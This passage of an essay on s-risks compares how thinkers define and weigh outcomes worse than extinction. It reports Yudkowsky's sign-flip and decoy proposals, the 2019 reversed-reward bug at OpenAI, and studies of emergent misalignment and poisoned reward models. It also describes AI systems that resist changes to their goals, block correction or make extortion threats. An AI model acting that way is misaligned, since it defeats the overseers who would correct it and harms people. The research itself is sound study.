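The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide focuses on involuntary suffering, but DiGiovanni says the definition does not require suffering to be involuntary. If a galaxy of ascetics chose lives of severe pain, their suffering could still be astronomical, yet someone who values autonomy might think they had fulfilled their potential and so see no existential catastrophe.

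### What a bad future falls short of

We identify an existential catastrophe by comparing the future with the good one humanity could have had. For a hyper-existential catastrophe, we compare it with painless extinction. Tomasik compares the suffering in a colonised universe with the suffering there would be without colonisation. One definition of "s-risk" instead compares future suffering with the suffering in Earth's history, and the other compares it with an average of possible futures.

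These baselines can give conflicting results even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose colonisation would produce a future worth 60 per cent of the best possible one, with a minority of 10<sup>25</sup> beings in agony. This future is a success compared with humanity's potential and much better than extinction, but it contains far more suffering than the Earth would have produced by itself. Whether it is an s-risk on the later definition depends on how much suffering people expected, so an optimist who expected almost none would have to call it one, while a pessimist might refuse to.

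### Suffering that ends

An s-risk, unlike an existential catastrophe, does not have to be permanent. Greaves describes a sadist who tortures an enormous population before 2200 but leaves the later future intact. He causes no existential catastrophe on the definition she prefers, but if there are enough victims, he causes a suffering catastrophe.

Daniel gives a toy example of a measure that would reduce suffering risk but hardly reduce extinction risk. Suppose engineers could guarantee that a superintelligent AI would shut down after a thousand years. This would do little about extinction, because the shutdown would not bring back people the AI had already killed. But it would prevent mass suffering caused by the AI from lasting longer than a thousand years. The AI might still have very many victims before it shut down, but it could not have spread more than a thousand light years, about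 a hundredth of the way across the galaxy.

Suffering counts whether or not it lasts, but people who study s-risks still pay close attention to permanence because it makes terrible outcomes easier to foresee and prevent. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide discusses "persistent states", conditions that the world would take a very long time to leave, if it ever left them. Nobody can trace the effects of a decision through millions of years, but it may be possible to predict whether the decision makes the world more likely to enter one persistent state than another within a few decades, and to judge which state is more likely to lead to great suffering.

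### Whether survival is good

Bostrom's calculations assume that most future lives will be good, whereas the definition of an s-risk includes no assumption about whether they will be. Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets whose outcomes are possible futures. A few of these futures are utopias, others mix great happiness with serious suffering, and the worst contain suffering on an unprecedented scale. The tickets are worth having to someone only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is greater than the ratio they think is needed for happiness to outweigh suffering.

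Two people can agree completely about which events are s-risks and still disagree about whether humanity should survive. Suppose both expect the future to contain ten units of happiness for every unit of suffering. If one thinks three units of happiness outweigh a unit of suffering, that person should want humanity to survive, while someone who thinks it takes 100 should not.

Althaus and Gloor think the ratio of expected happiness to expected suffering in the future is greater than one, and plausibly quite a bit greater, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. They reject an estimate of a million to one, which some prominent effective altruists had given them privately, because nobody has enough evidence for so extreme a figure. They add that the median future is less likely to be good than the average suggests, since a few unlikely futures with vast amounts of happiness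 account for most of the expected total. The typical future may therefore be bad even if the average is very good.

### Where Tomasik extends Bostrom and where he departs

Tomasik took much of his picture of the future from Bostrom, then asked how the creatures in that future would feel. This extended Bostrom's work, which had left "hellish" outcomes unexplored. Bostrom's own values give him reason to welcome the extension, since a permanent hell destroys humanity's potential.

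Tomasik disagrees with Bostrom about futures that go well for nearly everyone. If a future held 10<sup>35</sup> happy beings and 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy ones, Bostrom could regard the unhappy ones as a terrible flaw in a magnificent success. Tomasik judges the future by its suffering, so for him it is worse than an empty universe. The disagreement comes from his moral premise that the happiness doesn't make up for the suffering, so no discovery about computers or aliens would settle it.

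People can use the term "s-risk" without accepting that premise. Althaus and Gloor accept that values differ, and want people who work on s-risks to compromise with those who hope for a cosmic future. Both groups have reason to prevent the suffering of the 10<sup>25</sup> if the 10<sup>35</sup> can still live happily. They have to disagree when the only way to prevent that suffering is to give up the happy lives.

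## How an outcome worse than extinction could come about

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts the ways astronomical suffering could arise by whether anybody intends it. Incidental suffering is a by-product of pursuing another goal. "Agential" suffering is suffering that somebody causes on purpose. Natural suffering happens without any powerful agent. Baumann offers his examples as informed guesses and warns that together they might account for only a small part of the danger.

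His model for incidental suffering is factory farming, although it isn't an s-risk itself, since an s-risk would have to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide adds slavery, in which owners mostly tolerated the suffering because they gave the victims little moral weight. Tomasik's simulated battles and suffering subroutines are also cases of incidental suffering. Machines that do exactly what people want would not necessarily prevent such suffering. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that they could make people's present neglect of suffering permanent.

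Baumann counts suffering as incidental if it results from people spreading wildlife to other planets, and as natural if the animals already lived there. He worries less about natural suffering, because nobody has seen any alien life and he knows of little reason to expect a vast new natural source. Natural suffering also can't make a future worse than extinction by itself, since it would continue if humanity died out, so a hyper-existential catastrophe has to be incidental or deliberate.

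Given the same resources, suffering caused deliberately would probably be worse than suffering caused as a by-product. A civilisation that causes pain as a by-product has no reason to cause more than its purposes require, but an agent that aims at pain could devote whole galaxies to it. Such an agent could even be a machine that its designers wanted to serve human values.

### One sign away

Yudkowsky's separation principle is that the design of an artificial general intelligence should be far from any design that would produce a fate worse than death. In the Arbital entry, he imagines that programmers have written down *V*, an exact and complete description of human values that assigns a number to every possible future. They build a system to maximise *V* but aren't certain it will.

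*V* has to rank terrible futures as well as good ones. Suppose it gives the best future 1,000, a universe of paperclips 0, and the worst hell −1,000. If an error reverses the sign, the system maximises −*V*. The hell now scores 1,000, and the system pursues it as skilfully as it would have pursued the best future. The same error in a paperclip maximiser would only make it prevent paperclips.

A system that works perfectly may still be open to extortion. A blackmailer can work out which future *V* ranks lowest and threaten to bring it about. If the system gives in to threats, other agents have a reason to prepare the outcome it most opposes.

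Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy, *W*, to the system's original utility function, *V*, so that it maximises *U* = *V* + *W*. Under *W*, the worst possible event is that a certain meaningless string of characters appears on a piece of paper. Suppose covering the universe with such paper scores −1,000,000. If the sign of *U* flips, the paper scores about 1,000,000 and the worst hell only 1,000, so the machine makes paper. A blackmailer would also threaten to make paper. Everyone might still die, but the outcome would be no worse than a universe filled with paperclips.

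He thinks the decoy would fail in a system that can redesign itself. Under *U*, a universe full of that paper is an immense disaster, and it is likely to happen only if *W* is in the system's own goals. If the chance of a flip is one in ten thousand, keeping *W* carries an expected loss of 100 points. Without *W*, a flipped successor would create the hell instead, a loss of 1,000 points, so the expected loss is 0.1. The system therefore has good reason to build a successor without the decoy, which brings back the original danger.

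A second patch would give the system a reason to keep *W*. The decoy could be an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway, such as some rare arrangement of rocks. The penalty for a single occurrence would have to be small, or the system would neglect everything else to prevent it. Suppose it is 1 point, and the penalty for a universe full of such rocks is still a million. Deleting *W* would now lose the system about 1.1 points, because it would no longer prevent the natural occurrence, but keeping *W* would still lose it 100. On these figures, the system would keep the decoy only if it put the chance of a flip below about one in a million, which is when people would need the decoy least.

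Yudkowsky prefers to leave the dangerous information out. He thinks an early system should carry out limited tasks for its operators and avoid any side effects they have not approved. It would then avoid terrible side effects without containing any description of what makes them terrible. If its task were to build a hospital and disturb nothing else, reversing its goal might produce a machine that disturbed as much as possible. That could easily kill everyone, but the machine would have no particular reason to torture people.

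Nobody should therefore ask an early system to learn human values in general, because whatever lets it work out *V* also lets it work out the lowest point of *V*. If the system learns from examples that people label, Yudkowsky suggests they give death and everything worse the same "bad" label.

Two readers raised objections below the entry. The first pointed out that a system built this way would have no preference between causing an extinction and causing a hell if it had to do one or the other, and that it would not help a severely ill patient who was begging to die. Operators could make such choices while they were alive and in control, which answers part of the objection, but a system might face the choice after they had lost control. The reader accepted that how serious the problem is depends on how likely such a choice is.

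The other reader could not see how a system could learn what people value without learning what they disvalue. To find out whether someone values freedom from pain, the system has to compare it with pain. Giving death and everything worse a single label removes the comparisons among the worst outcomes. But a system that has learned that a minute of pain is bad and an hour is worse might infer the rest without them. Yudkowsky concedes that a simple error might still lead such a system to *V*, and claims only that it would be much further from hell than a system that had learned everything.

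### Near misses

On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik treats the reversed sign as an extreme case of a "near miss", an attempt to give an AI human values that narrowly fails. An AI with almost the right values might make enormous numbers of creatures that people would sympathise with but get something important wrong, whereas an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has little reason to make such creatures.

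In Tomasik's milder example, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy minds. Its idea of happiness is slightly wrong, so the minds it creates suffer from something like severe depression or schizophrenia. Because the AI isn't aiming at suffering, he expects far less of it than after a sign flip, but the result would still be terrifying.

Near misses can make good advocacy harmful. If campaigners persuade the designers that insects matter, a system with a reversed sign will torment insects as well as people. In the milder example, concern for cows could have a similar effect. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so a computer might be able to simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one person. Anyone who thinks a cow matters more than a twenty-eighth as much as a person would find a universe of depressed cows worse than one of depressed people.

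In a rough calculation, Tomasik supposes that the future would otherwise contain only a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Teaching an AI to oppose suffering could then prevent at most that millionth, whereas a sign flip would produce nearly all the suffering possible. If the chance of a flip is above one in a million, the teaching does more harm than good in expectation.

Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic, and it depends on what else the AI might value. Replacing a concern for suffering with classical utilitarianism would not help, because the worst possible future is the same under both views. The change would help only if the AI valued happiness and ignored suffering altogether. Tomasik jokes that this may be the only good argument for such a view.

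There would be no near misses if nobody tried to give AI human values or if everybody succeeded perfectly, so the risk is highest somewhere in between. More research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, could therefore raise or lower this risk, depending on how advanced the research already is.

Tomasik does not conclude that a near miss is worse on the whole than an indifferent AI. Nothing in a paperclip maximiser's goals would stop it from simulating an animal being eaten alive, while an AI with roughly human values might at least avoid causing the worst suffering. The near-miss AI might also misunderstand which things can feel, and so create fewer feeling minds than people would. He worries mainly that sign flips, even if very unlikely, could be terrible enough to outweigh these considerations.

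Sign errors do happen in written instructions. In 2016, an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked whether an email warning about Podesta's account was genuine. A colleague meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the account. Tomasik points out that a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

### A reversed reward in 2019

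A bug of this kind reversed the training of a language model, a program that generates text, at the AI company OpenAI. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were using human ratings to train the model to continue passages in a more positive tone. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict the ratings. In simplified form, the training maximised

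*r* − *βD*,

where *r* is the predicted rating, *D* measures how far the text has drifted from ordinary language, and *β* sets the weight of that penalty.

Reversing the whole expression would give −*r* + *βD*, which rewards drifting away from ordinary language and usually produces nonsense. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, leaving −*r* − *βD*, so the model wrote fluent text that people would rate as low as possible. Because the instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent.

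Ziegler and colleagues called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep while it happened and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to stop training, like the cord any worker at a Toyota factory can pull to stop the assembly line.

The bug shows that a single mistake can reverse a system's goal without reducing its competence. It is much weaker evidence that such a mistake could produce an outcome worse than extinction, because the model could only write text and its makers could correct the code and start again. A system powerful enough to cause such an outcome might also be able to prevent that correction.

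The incident also resembles an accidental trial of Yudkowsky's decoy. The instructions singled out one kind of text for very low ratings, and the reversed model produced that kind instead of searching for the cruellest text possible. This is some evidence that a decoy can attract a reversed system. But Yudkowsky expects the decoy to fail when a system can redesign its own goals, and this model could not, so the incident doesn't test that case.

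### Narrow training and broad malice

Researchers have since found that training can lead language models to produce malicious answers without a sign error. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment.

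Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained models on bad advice in eight other subjects, using 6,000 questions for each, and tested them on 44 prompts. A model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Rewarding a model for bad answers, without showing it examples of them, also made it broadly malicious.

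Wang and colleagues traced the change partly to a pattern inside the model that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made an ordinary model malicious, and weakening it made a malicious model behave better. About 200 harmless training examples were enough to undo the damage from training on insecure code. Soligo (2025) found that models misaligned by different data had learned nearly the same internal direction, with a similarity above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical.

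The closest experimental parallel to a sign flip involves reward models, which supply the scores used to train other systems. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) took an existing reward model, trained on 26 million comparisons between answers, and trained it on 1,000 more, all from either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer labelled as better. A control version learned only to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers. The table shows how often each version scored the harmful answer higher.

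| Test | Original | Politeness control | Medical harm | Financial harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on eight subjects | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Open-ended questions | 0.5% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |

The reversal spread from one subject to the other seven, and ordinary quality tests barely showed it. The overall score on a standard benchmark fell only from 83.8 to about 79. Language models from the same family changed less when Puri and Prakash trained them on the same comparisons. The models' preference for harmful answers rose from about 25 per cent to at most 71 per cent.

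Puri and Prakash reversed the labels on purpose. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, report that reversed labels are also common in ordinary human feedback, and propose a training method that resists them. But occasional mistakes scattered through a large dataset influence a model much less than 1,000 comparisons that are all reversed.

Yudkowsky welcomed the original discovery as possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far. In a comment that the blogger thezvi quotes in *On Emergent Misalignment*, he suggested that the model had a "central good-evil discriminator" that linked its good traits to one another. Such links may help people teach good behaviour. They also support his worry about separation, because a small change in one area can reverse much of the model's behaviour elsewhere.

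However, the malicious models don't behave as if they were maximising −*V*. thezvi describes them as doing what seems superficially worst, with no strategy behind it. Suggesting a bank robbery, for example, falls far short of aiming for the worst future that human values could identify. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expresses doubt that the "goodness" inside these models is real or that it reliably drives them. If it isn't real, a model that pursues its opposite is probably not pursuing what is actually worst by human values.

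The reversal is also less consistent than a true sign flip would be. Most of the reward model's judgments on open-ended questions were not reversed, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect in language models as broad but uneven. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained one model on six kinds of bad data. Some versions described themselves as misaligned, while others did harm but still described themselves as aligned.

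In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced the internal patterns to web pages about villainous characters and domination. Training on those pages did not reliably make models malicious, but training on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. These experiments make it more plausible that a system could switch from helping people to harming them, but they don't show that it would want its victims to suffer as much as possible.

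### Threats that someone carries out

Extortion is dangerous even between agents that all have the goals their makers intended. In their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor point out that if one side in a conflict is compassionate and the other is not, the second can threaten to create suffering, and the threat is effective because the first side cares about preventing it.

Suppose that the compassionate side would lose 5 units of value by giving in. The other side threatens to create a hell with a value of −1,000, and the compassionate side thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the threat is real. The expected loss from refusing is 20 units, so giving in looks better. But a side that always gives in encourages more threats. A firm policy of refusing would remove the motive for making them, if everybody knew about the policy and believed it.

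Such a threat might be carried out through misjudgment, if one side expects the other to yield and the other thinks the threat is a bluff. The center's guide notes that carrying it out would leave every party worse off, so they all have a reason to compromise. However, rational human opponents have the same reason and still go to war. The guide also suggests that training might favour AI systems with a desire for revenge, or that they might acquire one by imitating people.

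### Rulers who want others to suffer

People might also bring about an outcome worse than extinction on purpose. Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits played a part in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. These traits tend to occur together, along with a talent for manipulation. People who enjoy cruelty may therefore be unusually eager for power and unusually good at getting it.

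Past tyrants needed soldiers and officials who could turn against them, and every tyrant eventually died. Advanced AI could remove both limits by doing the work of the soldiers and officials and by continuing to enforce the ruler's wishes after his death. An AI with fixed goals would have reason to resist any change to them, because it would judge the change by its existing goals. Althaus and Baumann also mention mind uploading, which might let the ruler himself live on.

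A sadistic ruler might keep people in agony even after they are harmless, and so might a fanatic who thinks they deserve it. A ruler who wants only power would have no need to. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* warns that fanatics may think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers, a group that might include everyone who rejects their ideology. Sincere belief could be more dangerous than sadism here, because far more people can share it. Tomasik notes that many Christians and Muslims have regarded the eternal torture of most of humanity as just, though he expects such beliefs to decline as education spreads.

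Ideological fanatics are certain they already have the truth and see no point in further reflection, so Bostrom's hope that humanity would grow wiser before settling its ultimate aims offers little protection from them. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* therefore puts more weight on keeping powerful AI out of their hands, through controls on computing power, better information security and measures to prevent AI-enabled coups.

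Cruel people have taken over large countries, but history gives no evidence that anyone would keep up mass torture for a million years. Tomasik finds it hard to imagine most people wanting as much suffering as possible, since they share basic human instincts. That is reassuring if power is widely shared, but a single ruler with enough obedient machines would not need most people to agree.

### A narrow target or many routes

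Yudkowsky considers hell a narrow target, because only a very small set of outcomes would keep people alive and torment them. Most simple goals that a powerful AI might have would instead lead it to rearrange the universe in a way that merely killed everyone. He adds that it at least seems this way, and that "we sure hope so".

The narrowness also makes his remedy practical. Any machine powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that could destroy it, much as a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is close to one that gives −34. Designers can only try to prevent the error that would turn one into the other. But they don't have to build anything close to a machine that would cause an outcome worse than extinction, so they can keep their design far from such a machine as well as taking other precautions.

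Althaus and Gloor start with the many ways astronomical suffering could come about. Each may be unlikely, but only one has to happen. If there were ten independent ways, each with a 2 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18 per cent. They cite psychological research showing that people underestimate such combined chances, and sometimes even think at least one of several events is less likely to happen than a particular one of them.

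The sum depends on the routes being independent. If all ten would occur in exactly the same circumstances, such as a takeover by one badly designed AI, the total chance would still be 2 per cent. The 2 per cent figure is only an illustration. The center's guide gives two general reasons to expect s-risks to be very improbable: nobody has direct evidence of them, and most intelligent agents have goals other than causing suffering.

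Althaus and Gloor also argue that accidents are more likely to produce something terrible than something wonderful. The things people value highly are complex and fragile, so fewer arrangements of matter would count as very good than as very bad. They admit that an indifferent AI might create happy programs by accident as well as miserable ones, so their argument is stronger for people who give suffering extra weight.

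The two views conflict less than they seem to. Yudkowsky's argument mainly concerns machines that seek out the worst outcomes, and few of the goals a machine might have would make it do that. In most of the routes that Althaus and Gloor describe, an AI can cause suffering as a side effect, without caring about suffering at all. Even deliberate hells may be more likely than the small share of such goals suggests, because designers don't choose goals at random, and the goal of promoting human values is close to the goal of violating them.

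Althaus and Gloor's total of 18 per cent also includes futures that are not hells. It would include the future with 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings among 10<sup>35</sup> happy ones, which is far better than extinction on the total view. If only a tenth of the 18 per cent came from futures much worse than extinction, the chance of a hyper-existential catastrophe would be 1.8 per cent.

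## Choosing between more risk of extinction and more risk of hell

Measures that prevent extinction can make a permanent hell more likely. A world government strong enough to stop anyone from releasing a lethal virus might also be strong enough to oppress everyone forever. Pettigrew (2022) argues more generally, in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, that efforts to secure a long and happy future also raise the chance of a long and miserable one, because they may prevent extinction without making people's lives happy. Bostrom's best-known rule for such decisions treats extinction and permanent hell alike.

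### Maxipok

Maxipok is short for "maximise the probability of an OK outcome", where an OK outcome is any that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom proposed this rule for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity. Neither extinction nor a galaxy of torture is OK, so shifting probability from one to the other makes no difference under the rule.

The case for maxipok rests on very large numbers. Bostrom estimates 10<sup>16</sup> future lives on Earth, and 10<sup>52</sup> for a civilisation with minds in computers. Even if there is only a 1 per cent chance that such a civilisation is possible, the expected number of lives is 10<sup>50</sup>. Lowering existential risk by one chance in 10<sup>20</sup> would then be worth 10<sup>30</sup> lives, far more than anyone could save by ordinary means. In 2003 Bostrom wrote that for utilitarians who care only about expected value, reducing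 existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, shows how much these numbers take for granted. His model adds up the value of each future century:

*V* = Σ *P*(*t*) × *N*(*t*) × *Q*(*t*).

Here *P* is the probability that humanity reaches century *t*, *N* is the expected number of beings alive then, and *Q* is the average value of their lives. Bostrom's smaller figure of 10<sup>16</sup> lives assumes that humanity lasts ten million more centuries. If the risk of extinction stays at 1 per cent a century, humanity can expect to last only about 99 more, and the figure falls to about 10<sup>11</sup>. Sittler also reports Ord's result that, if the risk is the same in every century, halving it for this century alone adds half a century to humanity's expected lifespan, however high or low the risk is. A lower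 risk means a longer expected future but less risk to remove, and the two effects cancel. The gain is much larger if the danger is temporary. If the risk fell from 10 per cent a century to 0.1 per cent after a thousand years, halving it this century would add nearly twenty centuries.

An existential catastrophe can lower any of the three factors, and if *Q* falls below zero, every extra century makes the total worse.

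Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Bostrom rejected maximin in 2002 because nobody can rule out extinction entirely. If extinction is the worst case whatever people do, maximin implies that they should act as though it were imminent and enjoy themselves while they can. The rule is no better when hell is also possible, because it then ranks certain extinction above any policy with the slightest chance of hell, however good the policy's other possible outcomes.

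In his 2014 talk, Bostrom used chess programs to explain why he wanted a rule of thumb. A chess program cannot follow every line of play to the end, so it looks perhaps a dozen moves ahead and then judges the position by simple features, such as the remaining pieces and the safety of the king. "Maximise expected value" may be the right aim, but it gives almost no guidance, because judging an act by it requires working out the act's effects on the whole future. It is easier to judge whether an act makes existential catastrophe more likely. Bostrom thought maxipok was a reasonable compromise, but said it would sometimes give the wrong answer.

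### Two policies

One of the failures he mentioned involves hell. If there were a big risk of "some hell scenario", he said, people might want to accept slightly more existential risk in order to reduce it. Suppose that a flourishing future is worth 100, extinction 0 and hell −1,000, and that a government has to choose between two policies:

| Policy | Flourishing | Extinction | Hell | Expected value |
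|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 19% | 1% | 80 − 10 = 70 |
| B | 78% | 21.9% | 0.1% | 78 − 1 = 77 |

A follower of maxipok chooses A, because it gives an 80 per cent chance of an OK outcome and B gives only 78 per cent. But B has the higher expected value, because it lowers the chance of flourishing by two percentage points and the chance of hell by nine.

The better option depends on how bad hell is. If hell is worth *h*, B is better when 78 + 0.001*h* is greater than 80 + 0.01*h*, which is when *h* is below about −222. Anyone who would choose painless extinction over a gamble with a 69 per cent chance of flourishing and a 31 per cent chance of hell puts *h* below that number and should prefer B. I suspect most people would choose extinction even at far better odds if the hell lasted forever.

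Maximin ranks the two policies equally, since hell is the worst outcome under both. Knowing whether survival is good on the whole is not enough to choose between them either. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, argues that whether to concentrate on extinction or on suffering risks depends on whether the expected value of the future is positive or negative. Under policy A it is clearly positive, averaging about 86 if humanity avoids extinction. But moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to survival, with the same mix of good and bad futures, adds only 0.86 to the total, while moving one point from hell to extinction adds 10. So even when survival is good in expectation, people can have more reason to work on preventing hell than on preventing extinction.

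### Very bad and very unlikely

B remains better at much smaller probabilities if hell is bad enough. Suppose B lowers the chance of hell by only one in a billion and still lowers the chance of flourishing by two percentage points. B is then better if the value of hell is below −2 billion. Someone with a high exchange rate between happiness and suffering could easily value a galaxy of torture below that, and someone who thinks no amount of happiness makes up for such a hell would choose B for any reduction in its probability, however small.

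Forethought describes how the least likely outcomes can dominate expected value when people are unsure how good the best futures could be, and the same happens with hells. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a hell worth −1,000, a 0.1 per cent chance of one worth −100,000, and a 0.01 per cent chance of one worth −10 million. The expected losses are 10, 100 and 1,000. If each further hell is a hundred times worse and only ten times less likely, the total has no limit, and the least likely hells account for nearly all of it. If equally extreme heavens are also possible, the expected value of the future is undefined.

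Physics may limit how large a hell can get, but one that filled every reachable star system would still be bad enough to dominate most calculations. An upper limit on goodness would stop heavens from dominating them, but would not solve the problem for hells. A thought experiment suggests that badness has no such limit. The solar system is about to become a hell, and a new technology might painlessly end civilisation first, but if it fails, the hell will be ten times as large. Forethought thinks it fairly plausible that people should use the technology only if the chance of failure is below 10 per cent, which would imply that a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad.

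One could ignore very small probabilities. That would rule out the one-in-a-billion hell, but it would also rule out the argument that a one-in-10<sup>20</sup> cut in existential risk is worth 10<sup>30</sup> lives. It is inconsistent to defend maxipok by relying on tiny probabilities and then dismiss hell because it is improbable.

Bostrom's more modest remedy was to assume that a new argument changes the expected value of one's options by less than it appears to. His reason was that people who think about the whole future keep finding arguments that reverse their conclusions. For example, a single vote almost never decides an election, so voting seems pointless. But millions of lives may depend on the result, so it seems worthwhile again. Then again, a close election suggests that voters can't tell which candidate is better, and so on. Bostrom also advised against acting hastily, especially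 in ways that nobody can undo.

For uncertainty about morality itself, he suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to its probability. Delegates for a suffering-focused theory with a twentieth of the seats could not impose policy B merely because their theory assigned hell an enormous negative value. They could, however, bargain for precautions against hell that required little sacrifice by conceding issues they cared about less.

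This is only a weak objection to B as the table describes it, because people buy insurance against a 1 per cent chance of disaster. The reasoning becomes less trustworthy as the probabilities shrink. A guess of one in a billion could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and the choice would then depend almost entirely on the error.

### Whether survival is good in expectation

The table rests on the assumption that most surviving futures are good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz examined that assumption in December 2018 and concluded that reducing the risk of extinction has positive expected value. Besides their arguments about kinder descendants and the aliens who might replace them, they point out that pandemics, nuclear war and other things that might kill everyone are far more likely to cause a lesser catastrophe, after which the survivors might build a crueller world. Work against extinction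 also tends to encourage international cooperation, which is useful whatever the future is like.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide to s-risks, disagrees. Brauner and Grosse-Holz count happiness and suffering symmetrically, which DiGiovanni thinks has an unacceptable consequence. On the total view, a world with a large population of extremely happy people who never suffer would be worse than one with an even larger population in unrelieved agony, provided the second world also contained enough people whose lives were barely worth living. To avoid this, DiGiovanni would accept that some suffering is too intense for any amount of happiness to outweigh. That view has its own strange results near the threshold of intensity, and DiGiovanni claims only that the difficulties on both sides should leave people very unsure.

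Althaus and Gloor also argue that good futures are harder to produce than bad ones, which is a problem even for people who reject that moral view. Forethought makes a point about a different question that can serve as a reply. Almost no arrangement of matter is a working car, but General Motors reliably produces cars because it is trying to. Similarly, if people aim at good futures, it matters less that such futures are rare among all possible ones. Their rarity matters more for suffering that nobody intends, such as that of simulated animals.

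The two sides also disagree about how much more future agents will spend on altruistic aims than on the opposite, and neither side's ratio comes from data. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suppose a ratio of 40 to 1 and estimate that humanity would then relieve more suffering elsewhere in the universe than it created. DiGiovanni thinks 10 to 1 is the highest ratio one could justify, and with that single change the estimate is that humanity would create more suffering than it relieved.

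DiGiovanni thinks wild animals are one of the strongest reasons for a suffering-focused person to want humanity to survive, since only people are likely to help them. But if there is a one-in-a-million chance that humanity spreads wildlife, or simulations of it, on the scale of a million Earths, the expected addition is one Earth's worth of suffering animals, enough to cancel the benefit of rescuing the existing ones. This calculation multiplies a tiny, invented probability by an enormous amount of suffering, so it deserves the same suspicion as the one-in-a-billion chance of hell.

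DiGiovanni replies that people who want more cooperation should promote it directly. The point about lesser catastrophes doesn't apply to work on AI alignment, which is the top priority for many people who worry about extinction.

DiGiovanni does not conclude that anyone should make extinction more likely. Besides Tomasik's reasons for cooperating, trying to do so could cause a lesser catastrophe that leaves survivors in a worse world. Anyone unsure of their moral view has further reason to hold back. DiGiovanni recommends improving the lives that future beings will have if they exist, which people can support whether or not they expect the future to be good on balance.

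People who work on these questions do not all agree. In the EA Forum's *Discussion Thread* (2025) for a week of debate on extinction and the quality of the future, one participant thought a surviving civilisation would have positive value, "but not robustly". Another doubted that preventing extinction and improving the future were such distinct causes, because much work on global catastrophes deals with threats that would not kill everyone.

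### Keeping options open

Someone who cannot tell whether the future will be good may still want humanity to survive, because later generations will know more. If they find that spreading through space would be a disaster, they can stop, whereas extinction would remove that choice. This argument from option value fits Bostrom's hope that humanity would become wiser before settling its ultimate aims.

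The strength of this argument depends on whether later people would act on what they learned. Suppose space colonisation is equally likely to be worth 100 or −300, and staying at home is worth 0. Colonising without learning which value is correct has an expected value of −100. If people learn the value and always stop when it is negative, the expected value rises to 50. If they stop in the negative case only with probability *q*, the expected value is 50 − 150(1 − *q*), which is positive only when *q* is above two-thirds.

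Tomasik expects people often to make the wrong choice. He thinks the typical human impulse is to create more life and consciousness, so those who want to prevent suffering would probably lose the argument. The futures most likely to become hells are also those in which cruel or indifferent people hold power, and these people are the least likely to stop. Forethought points out that a dictator might even avoid moral arguments to keep from being persuaded.

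Tomasik nevertheless acknowledges that waiting to learn more may be efficient in an economist's sense, meaning that those who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still be better off. He suggests that people worried about suffering should actually receive this compensation, in the form of further concessions.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubts that the far future will contain vast numbers of lives not worth living, because people whose lives became that bad could end them. The commenter makes an exception for suffering that someone creates as a threat. There are other exceptions: animals cannot make that choice, a simulated mind might be unable to switch itself off, and a sadistic ruler would try to prevent escape.

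Option value therefore supports protecting people's ability to change course more strongly than it supports survival alone. Forethought suggests, among other measures, a temporary ban on claiming territory in space and international laws that lapse unless governments renew them. These could reduce the chance of a permanent hell without making extinction more likely, so people might not have to choose between A and B.

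### War between the stars

Maxipok seems to favour colonising space, because a disaster on one planet could then no longer kill everyone. In 2018 Torres argued against the rule because it favours colonisation. Torres expected humanity to divide, as it spread, into many species with different bodies, religions and political traditions. No government could keep the peace over such distances, so each civilisation would live in fear of the others. Torres took this picture from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who thought life without a common ruler would be a state of war. Torres also expected that someone would run simulations in which billions of minds suffered. On this view, colonisation makes extinction less likely but astronomical suffering more likely.

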